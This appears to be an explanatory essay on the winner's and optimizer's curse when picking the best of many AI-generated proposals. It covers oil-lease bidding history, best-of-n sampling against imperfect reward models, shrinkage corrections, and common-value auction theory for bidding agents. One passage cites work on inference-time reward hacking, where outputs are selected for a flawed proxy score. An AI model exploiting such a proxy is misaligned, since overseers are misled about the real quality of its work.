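# The winner's curse in choosing among many AI-generated proposals

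## What the winner's curse is, and how AI proposals are selected

The winner's curse is the tendency for the winner of a competition to be the one who most overestimated the prize, and so to end up disappointed or lose money. The name comes from auctions, but the effect can occur whenever someone picks the highest of several uncertain estimates. Suppose a firm asks twenty AI agents for a plan to cut its delivery costs, and each agent estimates how much its plan would save in total. The estimates range from $600,000 to $1.4 million. The firm carries out the plan with the highest estimate and saves $1 million.

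This can happen even if no agent lies. If all twenty plans were worth exactly $1 million and honest errors scattered the estimates around that figure, choosing the highest estimate would mean choosing the largest overestimate. Real plans differ in quality, so a high estimate partly reflects a good plan and partly an error in its favor. The $1.4 million plan may well be the best of the twenty, but the firm would be wrong to budget for $1.4 million.

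### The oil leases

Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell of the oil company Atlantic Richfield described the effect in 1971 in "Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations". As Capen recalls in AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved*, the company's predecessor, Atlantic Refining, bought nearly everything it bid on at a sale of Gulf of Mexico drilling leases in the early 1960s, which left it short of money for a couple of years. Management asked the research department for a remedy. At the next sale, everyone made a correction at the same time. The geologists lowered their odds of finding oil, the geophysicists shrank their targets, and Campbell took off about another 30 percent, so the company bought nothing.

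Other companies besides Atlantic did badly. The three men, whom Thaler quotes in *The Winner's Curse* (1988), reported that since 1950 the Gulf had paid the industry "something less than the local credit union". They explained how this could happen even if every company's experts were good at their job. Thaler illustrates the reasoning with a tract worth the same to every company. The estimates made by each company's experts are correct on average, but they vary widely because nobody can see the oil. Each company then bids somewhat less than its estimate. The highest bid tends to come from the company with the highest estimate, and that estimate is probably too high.

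Leaving room for profit does not change this. The economist John Kagel points out in AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* that if every company takes the same 30 percent off its estimate, the company with the highest estimate still wins.

A company that bids on hundreds of tracts can estimate their values correctly on average and still overestimate the ones it wins. Capen, Clapp and Campbell explained why in a passage that Randall (1990) reproduces in *How to Estimate Worth of Minor Value Oil, Gas Producing Properties at Public Auction*. Overvalued tracts can offset undervalued ones only if the company wins both. Under competition, it loses most of the tracts it has underestimated and keeps "a biased set", the ones it has overestimated. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) put this claim into a formal model and found that it held much more generally.

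The 1971 paper also reported that the highest bid from serious, informed competitors was commonly five to ten times the lowest, and sometimes a hundred times. At the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million, and on 77 percent of the tracts the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up. Thaler grants that such gaps do not prove anyone irrational, though they are consistent with the winner's curse. The curse gets worse with more rivals, because the highest of many estimates is likely to be further above the true value than the highest of a few. The 1971 paper says that a bidder who wins against 50 others should feel "ill."

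Many economists did not believe that oil companies would keep making such an expensive mistake. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, mention a simpler explanation, that companies complained about the curse to get rivals to lower their bids. Capen's own account gives this some support, because the company's head of research apparently saw publication as "legalized collusion". But the dispute is about whether bidders failed to allow for the selection of high estimates. Choosing the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to select an overestimate whether or not bidders allow for it, and the same applies to choosing among AI proposals.

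### Losing money and falling short

Thaler distinguishes two outcomes: the winner may pay more than the prize is worth and lose money, or may make a profit that is smaller than expected. Either could happen to the firm with the delivery plan. If the plan costs $1.2 million to carry out, the firm expected to gain $200,000 and instead loses $200,000. If it costs $300,000, the firm expected to gain $1.1 million and instead gains $700,000. The estimate is $400,000 too high in both cases, and the plan's cost determines whether the firm loses money.

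Evidence of disappointment is much easier to find than evidence of loss, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A buyer whose chosen proposals regularly fall short of their estimates may still profit from them.

Kagel and Levin complain that many theorists use the term in another sense, for the gap between a bidder's own estimate and what the prize is worth on average to a bidder who has won, even when the bidder allows for that gap in full. Such a bidder still faces the curse in this sense, despite avoiding it in both of Thaler's.

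### Scores and true values

A firm choosing among AI outputs often holds no auction, so the problem can be restated without bids. Each proposal has a true value, *v*, which is what it turns out to be worth once somebody has carried it out or checked it fully. The firm does not know *v* when choosing. An evaluator, which may be a person, a test or another model, gives each proposal a proxy score, *s*, and the firm takes the proposal with the highest score. If each score is the true value plus an error, *s* = *v* + *e*, then the overstatement, meaning the winner's score minus its true value, equals the winner's *e*.

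The errors may average zero over all the proposals, but the winner's error will still be positive on average, because a proposal with a positive error has a better chance of winning. The size of the winner's error depends on the number of proposals and on how much of the spread in scores is error.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, between a ground-truth reward and an imperfect proxy for it. If the proxy were perfect, choosing the top-scoring output would be the best possible strategy. The problem arises because the proxy differs from the true reward, and researchers have more than one name for it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) applies "winner's curse" to a system that keeps the best-scoring of several outputs. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) uses that name in its title but equates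 the overstatement of a best-scoring candidate with the optimizer's curse. The latter term is more exact when one decision-maker picks from noisy estimates and nobody bids.

A winning plan can also disappoint because of a shared error, one that affects all the proposals. For example, all twenty agents might have forgotten that the delivery firm would have to retrain its drivers. This omission inflates every estimate by about the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking, and the firm can't detect it by comparing the plans with one another. The firm would have had the same problem if it had considered only one plan.

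How much of the spread in estimates is error depends on the kind of prize. Kagel and Levin give the standard division. In a common-value auction, such as one for an oil tract, the prize is worth the same to everyone, but bidders estimate its value differently. In a private-value auction, each bidder knows exactly what the prize is worth to them, and these values differ. Most real auctions mix the two. For example, a buyer may value a painting both for the pleasure of looking at it and for its resale price. When values are purely private, a high bid reflects a real difference between bidders, and winning doesn't suggest that the winner made a mistake.

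AI agents bidding to do a job fall between these two cases. In *MarketBench*, a test of whether agents are fit to take part in markets, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) argue that an agent is a bundle of a base model, an execution environment, supporting software and whatever its operator has supplied, so costs and chances of success differ between agents, as in the private-value case. But twenty copies of one model with the same tools should have nearly the same true costs for a given job, so if their estimates differ widely, most of the difference is probably error. The textbook private-value case also doesn't fit any agent exactly, because it assumes that bidders know their own value or cost for certain. An agent that misjudges its own abilities can win because of that error, even when abilities differ.

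### Three ways to choose, and who pays for the error

The simplest way to get many proposals is to ask one model many times. In best-of-n sampling, the buyer draws n outputs, scores each with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. A reward model, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines it, assigns a number to a prompt and a response, with higher numbers for preferable responses to the same prompt. The number may represent human preferences or the correctness of mathematics or code. The buyer's own evaluator makes the estimate, and the buyer picks. If the score was too high, the buyer is left with the weaker output and has also paid to generate the n − 1 outputs it threw away. Because the score need not be in dollars or any other natural unit, an overestimate is harder to notice than a budget shortfall.

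The firm with twenty delivery plans is in the same position, even though the agents supplied the numbers, because it used their estimates as its scores and no agent had agreed to cover a shortfall.

When agents bid for the work, however, the agent makes the estimate, and the buyer or the auction rule picks. In the markets that Fradkin and Krishnan have in mind, an agent names a price and conveys its chance of success before anyone assigns the task. Bidding by agents is older than language models. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point to the Contract Net Protocol, in which one software agent announces a task, others submit bids according to their capabilities, and the announcer chooses among them.

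Who bears the loss from an error depends on the terms of payment. Fradkin and Krishnan consider a contract that pays only on success. An agent that spends *c* on an attempt and succeeds with probability *p* breaks even at a price of *c*/*p*. If an attempt costs $3 and the agent succeeds 60 percent of the time, its break-even price is $5. If it overestimates its chance of success at 90 percent, it can offer to do the job for $3.33 and undercut an equally able rival that estimates its chance correctly. It then collects $3.33 in 60 percent of attempts, so on average it receives $2 per attempt and loses $1. This is the same problem the oil company faces, except that the lowest estimate of cost wins instead of the highest estimate of value. If the buyer paid $3.33 whether or not the attempt succeeded, the agent would make 33 cents per attempt and the buyer would bear the cost of failures.

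Payment can also fall between these extremes. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) presents an experimental market in which AI agents hire one another. Agents submit a sealed price with a written proposal, and the agent that posted the task chooses among them by price, reputation and approach. The winner, or contractor, does the work at its own expense. It is guaranteed half its bid, and the poster decides after inspecting the work how much of the other half to pay. A contractor that bids $10 and spends $7 on the job makes $3 if the poster pays in full and loses $2 if the poster pays the minimum. The contractor has to estimate its own costs, and the poster has to estimate how good the proposed work will be. The contractor bears the whole of any error in its cost estimate. If the poster overestimates the quality of the work, it still pays at least half the price and also bears any harm the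 bad work does to the project it was for.

An organization may also hire an agent much as it would hire a contractor, on terms agreed beforehand. *Agents Companion* (2025), a Google whitepaper, proposes a standard form for this. The form must state the deliverables, how to verify them, and the expected cost and duration. The agent can reply that the task is underspecified, that it sees risks, or that the cost is too high. The two sides negotiate the estimate, and the requester decides which agent to engage. But "cost" in the whitepaper is largely a way to divide computing resources among competing requests, and the form has no field for what happens when the work falls short of the estimate. Unless the two sides add a term for this, the requester bears the shortfall.

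Tomašev and colleagues would add such terms. They want a contract that pairs each performance requirement with a way to verify it and an automatic penalty for breach. The contract would also protect the agent, for instance with compensation if the client cancels. A penalty shifts the loss only if another party pays it. A firm that runs all its agents itself still bears the loss, even if it deducts penalties from their accounts.

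In an oil auction, a winning bidder who overestimates a lease's value bears the loss, and the government that sold the lease keeps the overpayment. A buyer of services can gain from the same kind of mistake when an over-optimistic contractor charges less than the job costs, provided the contractor finishes it. A buyer who scores AI-generated proposals both holds the mistaken estimate and bears the loss, and there is no risk of loss on the other side to make the proposals more modest.

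Unlike the oil companies, the buyer can lower an estimate without losing anything to a rival. Atlantic Richfield came to bid about 30 percent of what it thought a lease was worth, a practice auction theorists call shading. Capen told AAPG Explorer that many managers disliked it because lower bids win fewer leases. A buyer who lowers the $1.4 million estimate to a more believable figure can still choose the same plan, and should compare the lower figure with the plan's cost.

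## Why the best-looking of many estimates is too high, and how to correct it

How far the firm should lower the $1.4 million estimate for its delivery plan depends on how much of the spread in the twenty estimates is error.

### Three options worth the same

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect, although *Decision making and postdecision surprises* (Harrison and March, 1984) had already discussed the gap between what a decision-maker expects from a choice and what it delivers. Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options, each with a true value of zero. An analyst estimates all three with independent errors that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the errors fall between −1 and 1.

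The highest of the three estimates is below zero only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. It averages 0.85, but the option is worth zero, so a buyer who takes the estimate at face value should expect to fall short by that much. With thirty options the shortfall is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Over many repetitions, A, one of the three options, wins a third of the time, and its estimate then averages 0.85. The other two-thirds of the time, its estimate averages about −0.42. These cancel out, so A's estimate is unbiased overall, but the buyer only takes A when it wins. Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022), in *Inference for Losers*, describe the same pattern in league tables of neighborhoods or firms, where the estimates at the top are too high and those at the bottom too low.

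If the options really differ, a good one can win without much luck, and the disappointment should be smaller. Smith and Winkler tested this by simulation, with the three true values set further and further apart. Their published figures fell quickly. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants then alerted them to an error in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) gives new figures:

| Spacing between true values | Chance of picking the best option | Expected disappointment, as published | Expected disappointment, corrected |
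|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

At a spacing of 1.0, which is one standard deviation of the error, the buyer picks the best option nearly three times in four but should still expect its value to fall short of the estimate by 0.54 on average across all picks. The published 0.22 is close to the gap between the winning estimate and the value of the best option, which leaves out the cases in which the buyer chooses a worse one. Anyone relying on the original table would wrongly conclude that moderate differences between options nearly remove the problem.

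### How much of the winner's lead is real

A buyer of AI proposals doesn't know how far apart their true values are, so it helps to treat those values as random draws too. Earlier, *s* and *e* stood for one proposal's score and its error. From here on, *s* is the standard deviation of the true values across proposals, and *e* is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose that both distributions are normal and that the errors are independent of each other and of the true values.

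Variances add, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *e*²). They are more spread out than the true values. The highest of *n* estimates then exceeds the average, in expectation, by

*k*(*n*) × √(*s*² + *e*²),

where *k*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for three draws, as in Smith and Winkler's example, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for sixteen and 2.51 for a hundred.

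To see how much of this lead is real, take all the proposals whose estimates are 20 points above average. Some are that good, and others had a lucky error. Under the normal assumptions, their true values are on average 20 × *h* points above average, where

*h* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

The quantity *h* is the reliability of the estimates, the share of their variance that comes from real differences. It ranges from 0, when the estimates differ only because of error, to 1, when they contain no error. The same rule applies to the winner. The other proposals' errors are unrelated to the winner's, so once the buyer knows the winner's estimate, the fact that it beat the others gives no further information about its value. A share *h* of the lead is therefore real, and 1 − *h* is overstatement. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, writes the overstatement in an equivalent form, *k*(*n*)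 × *e* × √(1 − *h*), and applies it to best-of-n sampling and to choosing between trained models.

The next table shows this calculation for two pools. In the first, the real spread and the error are equal, so *h* is 0.5. In the second, the proposals are much more alike, and *h* is 0.08.

| Proposals | Measured lead (*s* = 10, *e* = 10) | Real part | Overstatement | Measured lead (*s* = 3, *e* = 10) | Real part | Overstatement |
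|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.6 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 10.7 | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 18.4 | 1.5 | 16.9 |
| 100 | 35.5 | 17.7 | 17.7 | 26.2 | 2.2 | 24.0 |

In this model, a larger pool raises both the winner's true value and the overstatement, so overstatement alone is no reason to ask for fewer proposals. The cost of extra proposals may be a reason, because each one adds less true value as the pool grows. In the first pool, going from four proposals to sixteen adds about 5 points of true value, and the next 84 proposals add only about 5 more. With other kinds of error, a larger pool can even make the winner worse, as can happen with reward models. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that the average skill of those who survive selection may first rise and then fall.

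A buyer who knows *h* and the average value of such proposals doesn't need to know how many proposals there were to correct a particular estimate. The buyer should cut a lead of 25 points by the same share whether there were four rivals or four hundred. The number of proposals does affect how large a lead the buyer should expect.

Suppose the buyer in the first pool has sixteen proposals and can do four times as much scoring, either by adding proposals or by scoring the same ones more accurately. Sixty-four proposals, each scored as before, would give a winner about 16.6 points better than average and overstated by the same amount. Scoring each of the original sixteen four times with independent errors would halve *e*, because the error of an average falls with the square root of the number of scores. The winner would then be 15.8 points better than average and overstated by only 3.9, so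 the buyer would give up less than a point of value for a far more believable estimate. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) gives the same square-root relationship for models competing on a shared test set. If the models are equally good and the errors normal, the winner's average score is too high by an amount that halves each time the test set becomes four times as long.

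A simulation by the blogger titotal (2026), in *The best cause will disappoint you*, roughly checks the formula. It compares thirty charities whose true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars and whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the estimate for the top charity was typically about 50 lives too high, or around 25 percent of its true effect. With these numbers *h* is 0.8, and the formula predicts an overstatement of 46 lives, a quarter of the true lead.

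As with the oil tracts, overstatement does not average out over many decisions. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, considers someone who makes many separate choices between two options. Suppose a firm has two agents each propose a fix for each of 500 software faults. The two fixes are always equally good, and the estimates of their value have errors with a standard deviation of $1,000. Picking the better-looking fix overstates its value by only $564 on average, but the bias is upward in every choice, so the firm's forecast for the whole program will be about $282,000 too high. The choices themselves need not be wrong; as Gelman stresses, the problem is the naive estimate of their value.

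### Similar candidates, shared errors and uneven noise

In the second pool, with *s* = 3, the winner of a hundred appears to be 26 points better than average but is really about 2 points better. Repeated samples from one model can form a pool like this, because the plans may differ mainly in wording and detail while a noisy evaluator still spreads their scores widely. The buyer can't tell from the size of the lead that it is almost all error. But if the evaluator makes nearly the same error on every near-copy, the scores will bunch together and the lead will be small. So the buyer needs to know *s* relative to *e*, and can't infer it from the similarity of the plans alone.

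Discounting the winner's lead does not remove a shared error, such as all twenty agents forgetting the driver retraining. Suppose the average score in the first pool is 50 and the best of sixteen scores 75. Halving the lead of 25 gives the winner an expected true value of 62.5. If the evaluator overlooks a cost that should have taken 10 points off every plan, the buyer sees an average of 60 and a winner at 85. The lead is still 25, so halving it gives 72.5, which is 10 points too high. A buyer can correct this only with information from outside the pool, such as the results of earlier projects.

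Proposals may also differ in how hard they are to judge, and then the wrong one may win. In another of titotal's simulations, half of thirty charities are "grounded", with an error spread of 50, and half are "speculative", with an error spread of 200. The true effects come from the same distribution in both groups. The highest estimate belonged to a speculative charity 93 percent of the time, and most of those choices were wrong. Funding the top grounded charity instead saved nearly twice as many lives. This is consistent with the formula for the real part of the winner's lead, *k*(*n*) × *s* × √*h*. Since *h* is 0.8 in the grounded group and 0.2 in the speculative one, √*h* is twice as large in the grounded group.

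This result assumes that the two groups have the same distribution of true value. If speculative projects also varied more in true value, as ambitious ones plausibly do, excluding them could throw away the best projects. titotal likewise argues that error has to be judged against the spread of true effects. With AI proposals, a firm might have to choose between a routine change it can test overnight and a reorganization whose value an evaluator can only guess. A high score for the reorganization is weaker evidence of a good plan than the same score for the routine change.

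An evaluator may also consistently favor one kind of proposal, such as those written in a confident style. Arbuzov considers two groups that are equally good on average, where the evaluator adds *b* points to every score in one group and subtracts *b* from every score in the other. Among proposals with the same score, the disfavored ones are then better by 2 × *b* × *h* on average. With *b* = 5 and *h* = 0.5, a disfavored proposal that ties with a favored one is better by 5 points on average. Scoring everything again with the same evaluator would repeat the bias.

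Adopted proposals can be overrated even when they don't compete with each other. Suppose a firm receives AI proposals one at a time and adopts each one that scores at least 65, its break-even point, when the average score is 50 and *s* and *e* are both 10. About one in seven passes. Those that pass score 72 on average but are worth about 61, so the firm loses money on them on average. *The Satisficer's Curse* takes its name from this version, in which a decision-maker accepts whatever is good enough instead of looking for the best. The firm would have to require a score of 80 to break even on a proposal that just passes.

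The normal distribution is also an assumption, and the shape of the distribution matters most at the extreme end of the pool, where the winner comes from. titotal notes that occasional very large errors would make the curse worse. If true values were occasionally very large instead, an extreme estimate would be easier to believe.

### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy in Smith and Winkler's paper is to pull each estimate toward what the buyer would have expected before seeing it. That earlier expectation is the mean of the buyer's prior, the distribution of true values that the buyer considers plausible for proposals of this kind. In the normal model,

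corrected estimate = *h* × estimate + (1 − *h*) × prior mean.

The noisier the estimate, the more weight goes to the prior mean. If the twenty delivery plans' estimates average $1 million, the firm uses that average as its prior mean, and *h* is one-half, the winning estimate falls from $1.4 million to $1.2 million. If the plan costs $1.2 million to carry out, its expected gain falls from $200,000 to zero. Smith and Winkler call this kind of adjustment "disciplined skepticism".

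The correction removes the disappointment because it gives the buyer the expected true value given the estimates. An unbiased estimate averages out to the true value if the same proposal is estimated many times, but the buyer has only the estimates and wants to know the true value. Because the buyer chooses by looking only at the estimates, the winner's expected true value equals its corrected figure, whichever proposal wins. Expected disappointment is then zero, provided that the prior and the assumed error spreads are right. In titotal's simulation, the corrected estimate for the top charity was as likely to be too low as too high.

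Shrinking the estimates can change the order of the proposals if their noise differs, but not if they all have the same prior mean and the same *h*. For the mixed charities, the correction multiplies grounded estimates by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.2, so a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high to tie with a grounded one. The corrected ranking chose a grounded charity 90 percent of the time. It was right in about 75 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the uncorrected ranking, and it saved more lives than any of the simple strategies, including always choosing the best grounded charity.

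### Does the buyer know the prior?

The main objection to the method is that a real buyer has to guess *s* and *e*, which the programmer sets in a simulation. A former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell raises this objection in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). The analyst, who had been the point person for GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses, argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic because any particular prior is so hard to defend. Treating deep ignorance as a precise probability may just add another unreliable number. titotal, who favors the correction in principle, concedes much of this. The buyer never sees true values, so it is hard to tell their spread from the spread of the errors, and the errors may be correlated. A buyer who has checked the leading options closely has also already made some of the correction.

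GiveWell makes no explicit adjustment for the curse, partly for these reasons. But it multiplies its estimate for deworming programs by 0.13, because almost all the evidence for their effect on income came from follow-ups to one experiment. titotal thinks a further correction to this estimate would count the same problem twice, but suspects that GiveWell's approach may still favor the more uncertain programs.

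A commenter on the former analyst's post replies that any particular prior is also hard to attack. I think a better reply is that the buyer can't avoid choosing a value for *h*, because taking an estimate at face value is the same as setting *h* to 1, which is rarely the most defensible guess. The analyst suggests favoring options that look good under several different models, which may help if the models make different mistakes. But another commenter points out that a similar curse would then affect the number of models an option passes.

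A wrong guess about *h* can still be useful. Suppose the winner's estimate is 25 points above the prior mean and the true *h* is 0.5. A buyer who assumes 0.8 will overestimate the winner by 7.5 points on average, compared with 12.5 points without any correction. If the prior mean is right, shrinking reduces the expected error as long as the guess at *h* is off by less than 1 − *h*. This margin is larger when the estimates are noisy, because *h* is lower. If *h* is 0.8, a buyer who assumes less than 0.6 would do better not to shrink the estimates at all.

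The buyer can also estimate the prior from the pool. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a small example. Nine boxes hold gold coins. Each label shows the number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. A tenth box is accurately labeled 50. Should one take the box marked 60?

The nine noisy labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5. This leaves only 5 for real differences between the boxes, so *h* is about 0.07, and the estimate for the box marked 60 shrinks to about 49. The exact box is therefore the better choice. All nine noisy boxes actually held 45 coins, so the choice was correct, but the estimate was still 4 coins too high because the average of the nine noisy labels happened to be too high. Nine is a small number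 of candidates, and a buyer of AI proposals can often generate hundreds.

The dice example is easy because everybody knows how dice behave. With AI proposals, the buyer can measure the noise by scoring each one twice. If the errors in the two sets of scores are independent, the correlation between the sets is an estimate of *h*. But one evaluator's errors may not be independent. Suppose that *s* is 10, that the evaluator's lasting tastes shift its scores with a standard deviation of 10, and that random variation between scorings has a standard deviation of 5. The two sets of scores will have a correlation of 0.89, while the real reliability is only 0.44. A buyer who used 0.89 would remove only a fifth of the overstatement. A panel of evaluators helps only if their tastes differ. In Arbuzov's model, if the correlation between the tastes of twelve evaluators is 0.9, averaging their scores reduces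 the effect of those tastes about as much as averaging the scores of 1.1 independent evaluators would.

Completed projects avoid this difficulty because they show what proposals were really worth. If past plans that looked $200,000 better than average turned out $80,000 better, *h* is about 0.4, and the $1.4 million estimate for the delivery plan shrinks to $1.16 million. Past results can also reveal an error common to all proposals. The record usually covers only the plans that the firm carried out. This does no harm in the normal model if the firm chose them purely by their estimates, but it can distort *h* if managers also relied on hunches that the estimates left out.

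Simulations based on real data suggest that a prior estimated from the pool is useful but imperfect. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) reports simulations that used estimates of economic mobility in American neighborhoods to select those that looked best for children's prospects in each of the fifty largest commuting zones. Unadjusted estimates for these neighborhoods were severely biased in many zones. The usual correction, which estimates a normal prior from the data, reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. This correction works fully only when the true effects follow that normal distribution.

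The objection is strongest for a one-off decision with no comparable past projects, such as reorganizing a company. It is much weaker when a buyer draws many similar proposals from the same model, because the buyer can then measure the spread and the random noise. The evaluator's lasting tastes are harder to measure.

### Correcting the winner without a prior

Andrews and colleagues also developed a correction that needs no prior. It uses the fact that the winner had to beat the runner-up. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 10, the winner scored 75 and the runner-up scored 72. Since the winner won, its score had to be above 72, whatever its true value. The corrected estimate is the true value that would make 75 the median of its possible scores above 72, which is about 54. If the runner-up had scored 55, winning would have required much less luck, and the corrected value would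 be almost 75.

An estimate of this kind is as likely to be too high as too low, whichever option wins and whatever the true values are. When one option is far ahead, the correction disappears, so the buyer loses nothing by applying it. But in the example above, where the runner-up is only 3 points behind, the correction lowers the winner's estimate by 21 points. Andrews and colleagues find that when the options are close in value, their corrected estimate is typically further from the truth than the uncorrected one, and its uncertainty ranges can be very wide. They propose a hybrid method that limits these problems by accepting a small bias. I would expect near-ties among many samples from one model, so I would use the simplest form of the correction cautiously there.

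Ordinary confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95 percent of the time, have the same problem as the estimates. Andrews and colleagues find that they are fairly reliable for the better of two options but can miss the true value much more often for the best of ten or fifty. In data from an experiment on matching gifts to a charity, the corrected estimates for the best-performing offer fell below its ordinary interval.

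The simplest correction that needs no prior is a fresh evaluation. The buyer picks a winner using one set of scores, then estimates its value from new scores whose errors are independent of the errors in the first set. The new errors did not affect the choice, so they don't tend to be positive. In the pool of sixteen, the winner that scored 75 should score about 62.5 the second time. But if the buyer rechecks the top five and chooses again by the new scores, the new winner's score will also tend to be too high.

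Researchers often split their data, using half to choose a proposal and half to estimate its quality. This leaves them less information for the choice. In the pool of sixteen, choosing with half the scores would make the winner about 10.2 points better than average instead of 12.5. If new scores are available, it is better to choose using all the original ones and then evaluate the winner once more.

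These corrections don't work if the second evaluation repeats the first one's mistakes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers from *Management Science* that reported gains from using data to make decisions. All but two used a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under the new decisions. Some split the data, training one model to make the decisions and another to evaluate them. Bastani and colleagues show that this is not enough if the models' predictions are biased, even when they are accurate on past data. For example, standard training methods pull predictions toward zero where data are scarce, and an optimizer can choose decisions that look better because of the resulting errors.

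They tested for the problem in assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. In their simulated data, no method could beat random assignment, yet the model-based evaluation reported employment gains of around 60 percent. Published studies had reported gains of 22 to 75 percent. This doesn't prove that the published gains were false. After seeing the critique, one of the research teams produced new estimates without a predictive model and established that its method did improve employment. One way to get such estimates is to look only at past refugees who happened to go to the city the method would have chosen, and check whether they found jobs.

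The equivalent for an AI-generated plan is to try it on a small scale and measure the result. Asking a second language model to score the plan is a weaker check, because both models may have learned the same mistakes from similar data.

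## Bidding for a prize of common value: theory and experiments

An agent that bids for a job has to correct its estimate before it knows whether it has won, and usually without seeing anyone else's estimate. In auction theory, the agent works out what it would learn from winning and adjusts its bid accordingly.

### What winning implies about the prize

In the standard example, a prize is worth *v* to each of *n* bidders. Each bidder privately receives an estimate of *v*, called a signal, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between *v* − ε and *v* + ε. The errors are independent, and everyone knows ε and *n*. Using this flat distribution instead of the earlier bell curve makes the answers simple.

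The signals are then *n* points scattered at random along a line of length 2ε. On average they cut the line into *n* + 1 equal pieces, so the highest signal lies 2ε/(*n* + 1) below the top of the line at *v* + ε. It therefore exceeds the true value by an average of

ε − 2ε/(*n* + 1) = ε(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).

With ε = 20, the excess is about 6.7 for two bidders, 12 for four and 14.3 for six. It can never exceed 20, so the first few rivals increase it the most.

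A bidder knows its signal but not *v*, so it needs to reason in the other direction. Suppose its signal is 100, and that before seeing it the bidder thought all values across a wide range equally likely. The signal alone puts *v* somewhere between 80 and 120, with an average of 100. But if *v* were 118, most rivals would have signals above 100 and the bidder would probably lose. If *v* were 82, it would almost certainly win. Let *t* be the chance that any one rival's signal is below 100. It rises steadily from 0 when *v* is 120 to 1 when *v* is 80, and the chance that all *n* − 1 rivals are below 100 is *t* multiplied by itself *n* − 1 times. If we weight each possible value by that chance, *t* averages *n*/(*n* + 1), and the expected value of the prize to a winner with signal *x* is

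*x* − ε(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).

With three rivals, that is 88, or 12 below the signal.

This correction depends on the number of rivals, unlike the share by which a buyer shrinks the estimated value of the best of several different plans. The bidders are all estimating the same *v*, so each losing bidder's lower signal is evidence that *v* is lower than the winner thought.

### How much to shade

A bidder who bids 88 in this example breaks even on average. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the bidder can do better by bidding less. To see how much less, suppose all four bidders shade their bids by the same amount, and one considers raising its bid by a dollar.

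It would have won one auction in four anyway, and in those it now pays a dollar more, so the raise costs 25 cents on average. It also wins some auctions that it would have narrowly lost to a rival with almost the same signal. The chance of this is 1/(2ε), or one in forty. In these near-ties the prize is worth 90 on average, slightly more than 88 because one rival's signal is as high as the bidder's own. For the gain to equal the cost, each extra win must bring a profit of 40 × 25 cents, or $10. The bid is therefore 80. With *b* for the bid, the general condition is

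[*x* − ε(*n* − 2)/*n* − *b*] / (2ε) = 1/*n*,

which gives *b* = *x* − ε. If everyone bids this way, nobody can gain by changing, so this is the equilibrium. Since the winner's signal exceeds *v* by ε(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), its average profit is 2ε/(*n* + 1).

| Bidders (ε = 20) | Correction for winning | Expected profit | Total shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 20 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 20 |
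| 6 | 14.3 | 5.7 | 20 |

With uniform signals, the total shading does not change with the number of bidders. When there are more rivals, winning is stronger evidence that the bidder overestimated the prize, so bidders have reason to shade more. But more rivals also leave less room for profit, which reduces shading by exactly the same amount.

A bidder may understand the need for a profit margin but treat its signal as the value of the prize. By the same reasoning, it shades its bid by 2ε/*n*. Against one rival that is 20, the same as in equilibrium, so the mistake costs nothing. If four bidders all reason this way, each shades by 10 and the winner loses 2 on average. With six, each shades by only 6.7 and the winner loses 7.6 on average. Such bidders bid more aggressively as rivals are added, when they need to do the opposite.

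A careful bidder profits little when its rivals overbid. If three rivals each shade their bids by only 10, the best reply in this model is still to shade by 20. The careful bidder then makes about 6 per win but wins only 8 percent of auctions instead of 25 percent, so its expected profit per auction falls from 2 to about 0.5.

These formulas hold for signals at least ε away from the lowest and highest values the prize could have. Nearer those limits, bidders can also use the range to estimate the prize's value. For example, a bidder with a signal of 100 who knows that no prize is worth more than 90 can conclude from the range alone that they should bid below 90.

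In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. With purely private values, the best strategy is to bid what the prize is worth to you. With a common value, the equilibrium bid is what the prize would be worth if you were tied for the highest bid, which is 90 in the example with four bidders. If all four simply bid their signals, the winner pays the second-highest signal, which is on average 4 above the true value, and so loses 4 on average.

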